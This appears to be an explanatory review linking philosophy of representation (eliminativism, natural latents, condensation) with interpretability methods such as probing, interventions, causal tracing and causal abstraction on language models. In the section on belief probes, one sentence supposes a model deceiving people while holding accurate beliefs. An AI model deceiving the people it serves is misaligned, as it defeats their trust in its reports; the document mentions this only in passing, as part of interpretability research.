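Eliminativists think a mature science will replace the concepts of belief and desire, much as chemists replaced phlogiston. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that our everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs is an empirical theory, and a poor one. He said it had hardly improved since ancient Greece, explained little about sleep, memory or mental illness, and did not fit well with neuroscience. He and Patricia Churchland still kept a notion of representation, but they proposed to describe it in terms of patterns of activation across many neurons instead of sentences that a person believes.

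Stephen Stich's *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) objected that attributions of content are too vague for science. Stich described Mrs T, an elderly woman who had lost much of her memory. She still said that President McKinley had been assassinated, but no longer knew whether he was dead. It is unclear whether she believed what she said, because we judge what people believe partly by how similar they are to us. Stich proposed that psychologists should instead describe mental states by their form and causal relations, since such descriptions apply to Mrs T as well as to anyone else.

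The best reply is that everyday psychology lets us predict many things that we can't predict any other way. If a friend phones from another country and promises to be at the airport at three on Tuesday, we can predict where her body will be without knowing anything about her brain. Even if neuroscientists replaced the vocabulary of everyday psychology, they would still have to explain why its predictions succeed. Cases such as Mrs T show that some attributions of belief are vague, but geologists can study mountains even though the term "mountain" is also vague.

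Stich later gave up the argument for eliminativism because beliefs could exist even if our everyday theory of them is mostly false. People who thought that whales were fish were still talking about whales. Whether "belief" refers to something we have badly misdescribed or to nothing depends on how words refer, so the eliminativist also needs a theory of reference.

Egan discusses a narrower claim by Noam Chomsky about the science of vision. Chomsky holds that calling a state a "representation of an edge" is only a convenient way to classify it by its role in processing, and that the question of what a frog's visual state really represents has no meaningful answer. Egan agrees that such descriptions are not part of the theory proper, but thinks scientists still need them to show that their mechanism explains seeing.

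### Different sciences, different uses of "representation"

The word "representation" may also have no single meaning to explain. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare how philosophers, neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists use it, and distinguish three levels:

| Level | What makes a state a representation | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
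| Information | It varies with something in the world | It cannot be, since it only correlates |
| Usability | It carries information that would help with a goal, or has it in a form the system could use | It fails to fit the task or the decoder that researchers assume |
| Use | It actually affects later processing or behaviour | It makes the system act as if something false were true |

The levels suit different kinds of research. A computer scientist who compares ways of compressing images may need only the first. But the first level cannot explain why someone who puts on glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side. The person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as before. To explain the mistake, researchers need to know how the brain uses those states.

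Baker and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists have little reason to ask which of these "really is" representation. They informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference, using stickers. Some said they thought about representation at a more demanding level than they used in their publications, and none said the reverse. The poll was small and is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers sometimes switch between meanings of the word.

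Pluralism helps end disputes in which one researcher means correlation and another means use, but it does much less to settle what a given state represents. By the first standard, a cell in the visual cortex might represent an edge in an image, the boundary of an object and a piece of texture all at once. By the second, the answer depends on which task the researchers have in mind. Even by the third, knowing which cells control the frog's snapping has not settled what those cells represent. Baker and colleagues also accept that a system could meet all three standards without having a mind or understanding anything, so philosophers who want to explain human thought may need a more demanding notion of representation.

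## Concepts that two world models are guaranteed to share

We can ask whether two minds have the same concept of a wolf without first settling what makes either concept refer to wolves. John Wentworth's research programme starts from the first question. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) imagine Carol telling Alice and Bob a story in which a fox jumps. Each listener updates a model of the world, which Wentworth and Lorell treat as a set of variables with probabilities. On their account, a sentence's meaning for a listener is the values it leads that listener to give some of these variables. Alice's and Bob's models may be built quite differently, yet the two understand each other, so words must usually attach to variables that have counterparts in other people's models. Wentworth and Lorell call the search for such variables *interoperable semantics*.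 They want to know what a single word could mean, whereas linguists mostly study how word meanings combine into sentence meanings.

Wentworth calls the first version of the theory he hopes for "reductive semantics 1.0". He compares it to a fictional character who takes everything literally, although he expects it to handle some connotations too. It would include pointers to the speaker and the listener, for "I" and "you", and the context that a word such as "guest" implies. It could also represent the disapproval a word expresses, as the claim that something is bad for the speaker's goals, without listing those goals. Wentworth wants to use the structure of language as evidence about what human concepts are like. He does not propose aiming an AI at the theory's reading of "human flourishing".

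### Why there must be few candidate meanings

Children often learn a new word from a handful of examples, and sometimes from one. Suppose a child's view at a given moment contains a million bits, and a word could mean any set of possible views. There are 2^1,000,000 possible views, and each could be in the set or out of it, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) candidate meanings. A yes-or-no example provides at most one bit, so the child would need about 2^1,000,000 examples, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. With only 1,000 equally likely candidates, ten well-chosen examples could be enough, because 2^10 = 1,024. Children must therefore have ruled out nearly all the candidates before they hear the word.

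This shows only that children give the other meanings very little probability at the start, not that those meanings are impossible to learn. It also does not explain why children favour the same candidates as adults. Perhaps all human brains learn in much the same way, in which case a machine that learns differently might favour other candidates. Wentworth and Lorell think the structure of the environment explains much of this agreement, and their theorem makes no assumption about how either mind learned its model.

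A commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that people have more concepts than they can communicate, and can communicate more concepts than their language has common words for. So even a complete theory of which concepts can match would not predict a language's vocabulary.

### Agreement, mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee a match between two models' concepts. A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model, such as the bias of a die, that explains what people observe but that nobody observes directly. Two models can make the same predictions using different latent variables, which is a form of the indeterminacy that Quine described.

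Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, which might be two parts of a photograph or the state of a room at two times. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with Λᴮ. The theorem uses three conditions:

- *Agreement on observables.* Alice and Bob give every combination of observations the same probability: P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model).
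- *Mediation.* Once we know the latent variable, neither observation tells us anything more about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). For example, early rolls of a die help us predict later ones only by telling us about its bias.
- *Redundancy.* Each observation is enough on its own to work out the latent variable: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For example, we can tell the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of its frame.

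A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately a natural latent. We can estimate it accurately from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once we know it, learning the detailed state of one portion gives us almost no information about the state of a distant portion.

### Why Bob's variable must determine Alice's

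Suppose Bob's latent variable mediates between the observations X₁ and X₂, and Alice's is redundant. Given any value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything we work out from X₁ is independent of anything we work out from X₂.

Alice's variable might be the colour of the bicycle. Let q be the probability, given Bob's value, that the colour in the first patch is red. The probability for the second patch must also be q, because the two patches always match. Since they are independent given Bob's value, the probability that the first is red and the second is not is

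q(1 − q).

But this never happens, so q(1 − q) = 0 and q must be 0 or 1. Bob's value therefore settles whether the bicycle is red. The same reasoning applies to every other colour and every other value of Bob's variable, so Alice's variable is a function of Bob's. (We need agreement on observables because "the patches always match" has to be true in Bob's model as well as in Alice's.)

If Alice uses a natural latent, she can be sure that any mediating variable Bob uses determines it. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each variable determines the other, and they differ only in how Alice and Bob label the values.

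Alice can get this guarantee only if her variable is a natural latent. If she knows only that Bob's variable mediates between the observations, Bob could be using X₁ itself, which mediates trivially because the second observation adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. For the guarantee to cover this case, Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so her variable must also be a function of X₂. Together these two requirements are the redundancy condition. Alice's variable already has to mediate, because it has to explain how the observations are related, and a variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

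The same choice of X₁ shows that the guarantee is weaker than the word "share" suggests. If Bob's latent variable is a complete record of the first patch of the photograph, Alice can work out the bicycle's colour from it, but Bob has no separate variable for colour. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent variable contains the information, but not that Bob has the concept.

Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that he probably would. Every other mediating variable contains at least as much information as the natural latent, so a system with limited capacity that predicts one observation from another will tend to use the natural latent. This is plausible, but they have not proved it.

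### Coin flips and irises

Real observations rarely satisfy these conditions exactly. The theorem allows for this by measuring how far they fall short, in bits. The redundancy error, for instance, is the average uncertainty about the latent variable that remains when we know only one of the observations. If a mediating variable has error m and a redundant variable has error r, then knowing the mediating variable leaves at most

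m + 2r

bits of uncertainty about the redundant one.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails won, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly, so m = 0. The winner of the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same winner unless the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03, so the winner is substantially uncertain only for biases between about 0.47 and 0.53. These biases make up 6% of the range, and the uncertainty there is close to 1 bit, so the average should be around 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives r = 0.058. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about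 the winner, out of 1 bit.

The winner is not a natural latent. It does not distinguish a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.9, so it cannot explain why the two batches contain similar numbers of heads. The bias is much closer to being a natural latent, since either batch gives a good estimate of it.

In the 2024 post, Wentworth and Lorell also tried the idea on real data, a standard set of about 150 irises with four measurements per flower. They ran a clustering program twice from different starting points, treating one run as Alice and the other as Bob. Each run's cluster labels carried about 1.57 bits of information. Knowing one run's label left 0.222 bits of uncertainty about the other's, or 14% of the total. The theorem's bounds were 0.366 bits in one direction and 0.444 in the other.

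This is an encouraging illustration, but a weak test of whether different minds converge. Both runs used the same program and the same data. The program also assumes that the measurements are independent within each cluster, so mediation held by design, whether or not it holds for real irises. The test used a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that the label can be recovered when any one of the four measurements is missing. The bounds also don't account for the somewhat different predictions the two runs made about new flowers.

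### How shared observations reveal the match

Putnam showed with his permutation argument that the internal roles of concepts do not determine reference on their own. Pairing Alice's concepts with Bob's is easier, because they can look at the same things.

Suppose Alice sorts irises into groups 1, 2 and 3, and Bob sorts them into groups A, B and C. They examine the same flower, and Alice puts it in group 2 while Bob puts it in group C. If both groupings are natural latents, the groups must correspond one to one, so 2 corresponds to C. A flower from a different group gives them a second match, and the third follows by elimination. Neither needs to know how the other's brain works. Engineers could do the same with two neural networks by running both on the same photographs and recording which states occur together.

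This also explains how a child could learn a word from one example. If the child has already sorted objects into groups, an adult who points at a flower and says "iris" only has to show which group the word names.

### What the theorem assumes

Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the observations. They can disagree about everything else, so a person could still share the concept of a cup with a machine that understands economics far better. But the 2025 theorem requires exact agreement. In the 2024 post, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they did not know how to handle approximate agreement and that their first attempt had failed. This is a serious gap, because a machine that predicts something better than people do assigns it different probabilities.

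The two models must also divide the world into observations in the same way, because the division can determine which concept emerges. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* shows this with a simulated teacup made of particles. If each observation is the state of all the particles at one time, the natural latent is roughly the cup's shape, which stays the same as the cup moves. If each observation is the path of one particle, the natural latent is the movement of the whole cup, because the particles move together. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that nouns such as "teacup" refer to clusters of similar shapes, and verbs to clusters of similar movements, such as free fall.

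They admit that this sketch has large gaps. With two cups in the room, the method would produce one variable for both shapes. It also doesn't specify which features of a shape to cluster on. Wentworth is willing to assume that different minds agree about what is near what in space and time, and hopes to build the other divisions on that. This assumption is reasonable for people and for robots that move around, but it is less clear how it applies to a model trained only on text, where the nearest thing to a word is the next word.

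A natural latent may not exist. Two observations have an exact one only if we can read some fact off either observation with certainty, and the observations are independent once we know that fact. The heights of two brothers are related, but we can't tell from either height alone what mixture of genes and upbringing explains why. In such cases the theorem doesn't guarantee that Alice and Bob use the same concept, even if they do.

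Matching connects Alice's concepts only to Bob's, much as aligning English with German connects only the two languages, so even a perfect match would not show what either concept is about.

A reductive theorist could also claim that a state refers to the natural latent it tracks, which would make natural latents part of a causal theory of content. This claim is appealing because mediation and redundancy errors provide a practical measure, in bits, which Yudkowsky's simple boundary and Lewis's natural properties both lacked. But the measure depends on the choice of observations, so the theorist would also have to say which observations count.

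### Eisenstat's theory of condensation

Natural latents concern one shared variable at a time, but people have concepts at many levels of generality. What we know about a particular poodle depends partly on what we know about dogs and animals in general. Sam Eisenstat's "Condensation: a theory of concepts" (2025) describes a system of many latent variables, each tagged with the observations it helps explain.

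In *Condensation*, a review of the theory, Demski (2025) compares such a system to the notebooks at an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. Repeating a fact in two notebooks is wasteful when a visitor's questions require both, and putting unrelated facts in one notebook is wasteful when a visitor needs only some of them. The best arrangement keeps the information that several questions share in a separate notebook, tagged with exactly those questions.

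*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Three words are then chosen independently, each equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Any single word carries 2 bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. The first two words together carry 3 bits, because they share a topic.

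| How we store the information | Bits fetched for words 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Each word whole, under its own tag | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| The topic once, tagged with all three words, plus one bit for each word | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| The topic tagged only with words 2 and 3, and word 1 whole | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

A condensation is *perfect* if answering any set of questions requires reading only as much information as the answers contain, as in the middle row. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same observations must largely agree. For any set of tags, everything Alice stores under all of those tags, with or without others, determines everything Bob stores in the corresponding places, and vice versa. Alice and Bob can differ in how they divide information between the levels. Another theorem covers approximately perfect condensations.

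*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. To turn a natural latent into a condensation, we tag it with all the observations and store each observation under its own tag. Conversely, a good condensation yields many natural latents, one for each suitable group of observations, though some satisfy only the weaker form of redundancy used in the iris test.

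Condensation is therefore the more general theory, but it doesn't always apply either. Demski notes that some data have no perfect condensation, even approximately, because of how their information is spread across several observations. Suppose two lamps are on or off at random, and a third is on if and only if exactly one of them is on. Any two lamps are independent, so no pair has common information to store in a shared notebook. But the three lamps together carry only 2 bits, and storing them separately takes 3.

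Demski also objects that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is required. Neither does the theory of natural latents. Both theorems show that one person's variable is a function of another's, but that function could be too complicated for anyone to compute.

### Work on condensation in 2026

The later mathematics is mainly an attempt to find conditions that more realistic data could meet. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) defines "almost perfect" condensation, in which each latent variable can be recovered from a large enough share of the relevant observations. Eisenstat expects that when the tags are different enough from one another, each of Alice's variables will correspond to one of Bob's. If the tags are too similar, each of her variables should still follow from a small set of his. The post sketches the reasoning without a full proof. Its main worked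 example uses rolls of biased dice, and Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples.

Another post, *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions and the conditioned score* (2026), connects this definition with a score for how much information must be fetched. A low score implies two of the main conditions for almost perfect condensation. The post's proof of the converse requires a stronger version of one of those conditions.

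Kirchner tried to compute the cost for concepts found in real networks. One experiment used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on the first eight words of children's stories. Kirchner compared three ways of extracting features from its activations: a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation using a few features out of many; principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most; and random directions. The autoencoder's features had the lowest cost and the random ones the highest. But when the model's task was to recall which of 50 words appeared first in a list, principal component analysis did better than the autoencoder. The autoencoder used a separate feature for each of several words, which is an inefficient way to store a choice among 50.

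These results suggest that the cost is useful for comparing methods of finding features. They do not show that different minds share concepts, because Kirchner did not test whether two good condensations agree. Kirchner proposes testing this directly by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts with the same tags. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten people working full time, which may partly explain why the theory is so far ahead of the experiments.

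### Whether parts of a photograph reveal snow or wolves

To apply these theories to the snow classifier, we have to divide each photograph into observations. Suppose X₁ is the part that shows the animal and X₂ is the part that shows the surroundings. For simplicity, assume X₁ reveals only whether the animal is a wolf or a dog, and X₂ only whether there is snow.

Neither "wolf" nor "snow" is then a natural latent. Both mediate, because each is one of the two observations, but neither is redundant. Seeing the animal leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the background, and seeing the background leaves the same amount about the animal. No other variable is an exact natural latent either, because all four combinations of animal and background occur, so nothing informative can be determined with certainty from each part alone. Alice could therefore explain the photographs with "wolf" and Bob with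 "snow", with no guarantee that either variable determines the other.

Other ways of dividing the picture give definite answers. Suppose that when there is snow, it always covers the ground on both sides of the animal, and that the observations are the left and right parts of the background. Either part then reveals whether there is snow. If the two parts have nothing else in common, snow is a natural latent, and U matches it exactly. If the observations are instead the animal's head and hindquarters, "wolf" is the natural latent under similar assumptions, and U carries only 0.53 bits of the 1 bit of information in "wolf". Which concept is the natural latent therefore depends on which parts of the picture we compare.

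Condensation can include both concepts, with "snow" tagged to patches of background and "wolf" to patches of animal. But storing them separately takes 2 bits, while together they carry only 1.47 bits of information, so the condensation isn't perfect. If half of the wolves and half of the dogs had appeared in snow, the two variables would be independent and this waste would disappear. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) supports a similar conclusion with a different theorem, which shows that a learner can recover hidden concepts if the data vary enough between classes.

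Real photographs are harder cases than these examples. Eisenstat doubts that the colours at different points of a visual scene allow almost perfect condensation in general, even in a version adapted to geometry. The difficulty is that things in a scene overlap in scale. For example, we may need to see a particular large branch to know a tree's overall shape, so we cannot cleanly separate our knowledge of the tree from our knowledge of the branch.

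However we divide the photographs, we cannot separate snow from the pattern of pixels it produces, because in this example each determines the other and the theorems treat two such variables as the same. We could separate them by adding another kind of observation, such as a recording of footsteps beside the camera. Snow affects both the picture and the sound, whereas white sand could produce similar pixels without the crunch. This would help the engineers distinguish snow from pixels in their own model of the scene. But because the classifier never receives the recording, the recording would not show whether U represents snow or the pixel pattern.

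## Whether probing and intervention can settle what a network's state is about

Engineers who want to know what U represents can also experiment on the classifier. They can train a probe to read a property off its activations, or intervene on an activation and see whether the label changes. A probe tests what a state indicates, which is the relation Dretske and Fodor started from. An intervention tests how the rest of the network uses the state, which matters more to Millikan, Shea and conceptual role theorists. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between the claim that a simple probe can read a feature from a network's activations and the claim that the network uses the feature to produce its output. Probing alone cannot establish the second claim.

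### What a probe detects

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains what a successful probe shows. Let Z be a property, such as whether a photograph shows a wolf, and let h be the activations. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know h. If we measure a probe's error in bits, its expected value cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a probe with a small error guarantees a minimum amount of information. For example, the best probe for wolves attached to U would have an error of 0.47 bits, which is exactly the uncertainty that U leaves about them.

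A probe may succeed because of the processing it does itself. As Baker and colleagues point out, the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before it can use that information. A probe that was itself a good image classifier could detect wolves in those signals, or in the raw pixels of a photograph. Researchers therefore often prefer *linear* probes, which compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Units in the next layer typically start with a weighted sum too, so they could easily use whatever a linear probe finds, though they don't necessarily do so.

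### Reading and changing an Othello board

Li and colleagues trained probes that could classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this was not enough to show that the model represented the board, because a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and compute the position itself.

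Li and colleagues therefore also intervened by changing the activations until the probe decoded a different piece on a chosen square, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no list of legal moves could produce, which makes it harder to argue that the activations represent only the list of moves. But the activations for each square could still represent a fact about the list, such as that the moves so far have left the square black, and the intervention could have combined facts that never occur together.

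Li and colleagues' probes were small neural networks. Linear probes did much worse, which suggested that the model encoded the board in a complicated way. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked well if they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white".

Some simple algebra shows how this could happen. Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black when m and t are equal:

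| Player to move | Owner of the piece | Colour of the piece |
|---|---|---|
| Black (t = 1) | the player to move (m = 1) | black |
| Black (t = 1) | the opponent (m = −1) | white |
| White (t = −1) | the player to move (m = 1) | white |
| White (t = −1) | the opponent (m = −1) | black |

Suppose the activations store m and t separately. A linear probe for colour would need numbers a, b and k that make am + bt + k positive for black pieces and negative for white ones. Adding the two conditions for black gives 2k > 0, and adding the two for white gives 2k < 0, so no such numbers exist. But a linear probe for m only has to read m.

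The activations carry the same information under both sets of labels, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. An account based on information alone therefore gives no reason to prefer "mine" to "black", but an account based on use does. A legal move in Othello traps the opponent's pieces between the player's own, whichever colour the player has, so a model that stores ownership can use one set of calculations for both colours. This is a good reason to say that the state represents ownership rather than colour, although "mine" is only a convenient label, since the model predicts both players' moves and does not play for either side. The example also shows that a probe may fail because the researchers tested for the wrong property.

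### Harding's three conditions

Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, and turns each into a test:

1. *Information.* The activations carry information about the property. We test this by looking for a successful probe.
2. *Use.* The system uses that information in its task. We test this by removing the information, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse.
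3. *Misrepresentation.* The activations can be wrong about the property. We test this by changing them to match the truth, again leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the output improves.

Suppose that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could change the activations so that part-of-speech probes label the word a noun, then check whether the model now classifies the sentence as grammatical. If it does, this supports the explanation that the model misrepresented the word.

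Changing the information about one property without affecting the rest is difficult, because the same activations can carry information about many properties. If a researcher removes the information about whether a noun is singular and also accidentally scrambles the grammatical structure, a worse output does not show that the model was using the noun's number. Harding therefore requires that probes for all other properties give approximately the same answers after the intervention as before it. Harding also admits that nobody knows exactly how later layers decode the activations. The tests use successful probes as stand-ins for those layers, but it is an open question which probes can plausibly stand in for them.

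Harding meant these conditions as components that defenders of different theories could adapt, and the snow unit shows why they would have to. The use test cannot show whether U represents snow or wolves, because U is a single number, so any change to what it indicates about snow also changes what it indicates about wolves. The misrepresentation test is more informative. If U represents wolves, it is wrong about 100 photographs, and correcting it corrects the label every time, whereas if U represents snow, it is not wrong about any of the original photographs. But if white sand also activated U and the engineers showed the classifier a wolf on a white beach, they would have to turn U off to correct it about snow, which would change the correct label, "wolf", to "dog".

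So the test supports "wolf" only because the task is to label wolves. If the engineers had trained a classifier with identical weights to detect snow, the same correction would have improved its output. Harding defines the second and third conditions relative to a task, so we cannot use the experiment to determine what U represents until we specify the task.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful in explanations. It also rejects the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. The first objection is reasonable for a state that a model uses in many tasks. But without a task or some other standard of success, the engineers could not say whether U was wrong about the wolf on the beach.

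### Looking for a model's beliefs

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes were highly accurate on data that included sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein added negations in an earlier study, which they summarise in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would give about 50%. The probes failed even when their training had included other negated sentences, so they had probably detected something that accompanied truth in the original data rather than truth itself.

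Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find beliefs by training a probe on statements that weren't labelled true or false. They relied on consistency, for instance that a statement and its negation should not both count as true. This method was also fragile because, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain, many properties besides truth are consistent in this way, such as being true in some imaginary world or being what most Westerners believe. This is the disjunction problem again, since consistency alone doesn't determine which of these properties the probe has found.

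Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a state to count as a belief-like representation of truth. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* The state is mostly right about questions to which the model should know the answers.
- *Coherence.* It respects logic and gives the same answer when we rephrase a statement. A model that represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true.
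- *Uniformity.* The same method of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use.* The model uses the state as a belief when it decides what to output.

The accuracy condition resembles Davidson's principle of charity, since both start from beliefs about obvious matters. Researchers can test accuracy only with statements they are sure are true or false, which excludes many of the questions they would most like to ask, such as whether an economic theory is correct. They could include popular misconceptions to separate truth from what most people believe, but they cannot easily separate truth from what scientists accept, because they rely on scientists to label the statements.

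Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) found evidence against uniformity, since the direction in activation space that separated true from false statements differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. They also tested use by shifting activations along such a direction, which made a model treat false statements as true. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a more demanding test. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain rather than a newspaper. If we shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should recommend the newspaper. Such tests are hard to design in general, because accurate beliefs are as useful to a system that deceives people as to one that tells them the truth.

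The conditions are clearly better than accuracy alone, and they do not depend on which models researchers tested in 2023. But the uniformity condition is partly about what is convenient for the people reading the state. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might keep track of truth in a different way for each subject. It would then in some sense have beliefs but no single representation of truth. An experiment could show that such a model lacks beliefs only if we had already decided that beliefs have to be uniform.

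### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Before Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they tried to find where a model stores such facts. They used a method called *causal tracing*:

1. Run the model on a prompt that asks for a fact, such as the city where the tower stands, and record every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answers "Paris".
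3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring a few activations from the first run, and see which ones bring back "Paris".

Early in processing, the most effective activations were in the middle layers, at the last word or part-word of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues inferred that the weights in these layers stored the fact, and then made their edit by changing one set of them.

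*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) casts doubt on whether the edit confirms the tracing. The study compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well editing that layer worked, and found almost no relationship. Researchers could often change a fact by editing layers where tracing had not located it. Similarly, cutting a radio's power cable or speaker wire silences it, but neither cut shows where the radio stores its list of stations.

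The edit therefore shows that these weights affect the model's answers about the tower, but it is weak evidence that the model originally stored its belief there. An intervention can give a network a state it did not have before, so researchers need further evidence to call the result the model's own belief.

### When every network matches every algorithm

Researchers often use *causal abstraction* to test a whole hypothesis about how a network works. They write down a simple algorithm and check whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a model has to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Anna". One possible algorithm works out whether the giver was named first or second, stores the result, and outputs the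 other name.

To test this, we run the algorithm on a second sentence, in which the giver is the person named first, and copy the result it stores into its run on the first sentence. The algorithm now answers "Ben". If the network stores the same result somewhere, copying the corresponding part of its activations should have the same effect. Researchers report the proportion of such tests in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

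The relevant part of the activations might be spread over many units, so researchers train a reversible mapping from the activations to new variables. They swap one or more of these variables between the two runs, then convert the result back into activations. In a linear mapping, each new variable is a weighted sum of the activations, but non-linear mappings can be much more flexible.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be as flexible as we like, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, some activations would produce it. Roughly, the mapping can recover the sentences the network received from its activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output activations that make the network give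 that answer, so the match reflects what the mapping can compute rather than what the network can.

The experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. One used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, of which only the larger ones learned to complete the sentences. With a flexible mapping, however, the algorithm matched even untrained models, whose weights were still random, in 100% of tests. In another experiment, the algorithm's match with an untrained network exceeded 80% on a task of comparing pairs of number lists.

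This result closely resembles Newman's objection that a match in structure is trivial if we can define the relations however we like. A match under an unrestricted mapping shows little more than that the activations distinguish the inputs and can produce all the outputs. Interventions do not avoid this problem here, even though they test what causes what, because the researchers also choose which change to the activations counts as changing the algorithm's variable.

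However, the proof shows only that a suitable mapping exists, not that training will find one that works on new examples. One trained mapping did badly when tested on sentences with names that were not in its training data. Requiring a mapping to work for new names is a real constraint, much as requiring Newman's relation to hold for objects nobody had listed in advance would be.

### Restricting the mapping

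One response is to allow only linear mappings. In the sentence task, the match under a linear mapping improved as the model learned the task, which we would expect if the mapping detected the model's own algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot justify the restriction formally, and the match sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task. In support of the restriction, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, though some linear features need several dimensions. If that remains true, researchers lose little by considering only linear mappings.

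But even a linear mapping can mislead. Suppose the snow classifier has another unit, E, which is 1 for a wolf's ears and −1 for a dog's, and which has no effect on later layers. Let U be 1 when there is snow and −1 when there is not. For a dog on grass, both units are −1 and the label is "dog". We can describe the same state using E and the difference U − E, which is 0. If we copy E = 1 from a photograph of a wolf and keep the difference at 0, U also becomes 1, and the label changes to "wolf". The change in U caused the new label, although the intervention makes E appear to control it.

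Sutter, Yao and colleagues (*Parasite Features*, 2026) call this kind of result a parasite feature and found examples in real models using linear mappings. In Pythia-1b, they tested a rule that English does not have, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". They found a mapping under which changing the subject's gender changed which verb the model gave a higher probability.

Their second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. Researchers had proposed that language models add two-digit numbers by storing whether to carry a one. If Llama 3.1 8B does this, copying the absence of a carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should lower its answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a linear mapping that reliably produced such changes. But when they removed the two dimensions it relied on, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before.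 Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The loss was slightly larger than we would expect by chance, but much smaller than we would expect if the model depended on these dimensions to carry.

The problem was also visible in the geometry. One direction separated sums that needed a carry from those that did not, but a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement in number, a single direction could both separate the cases and change the answer. Checks like these can expose a false match. However, a model may sometimes compensate for a part that researchers have removed, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the model never used that part.

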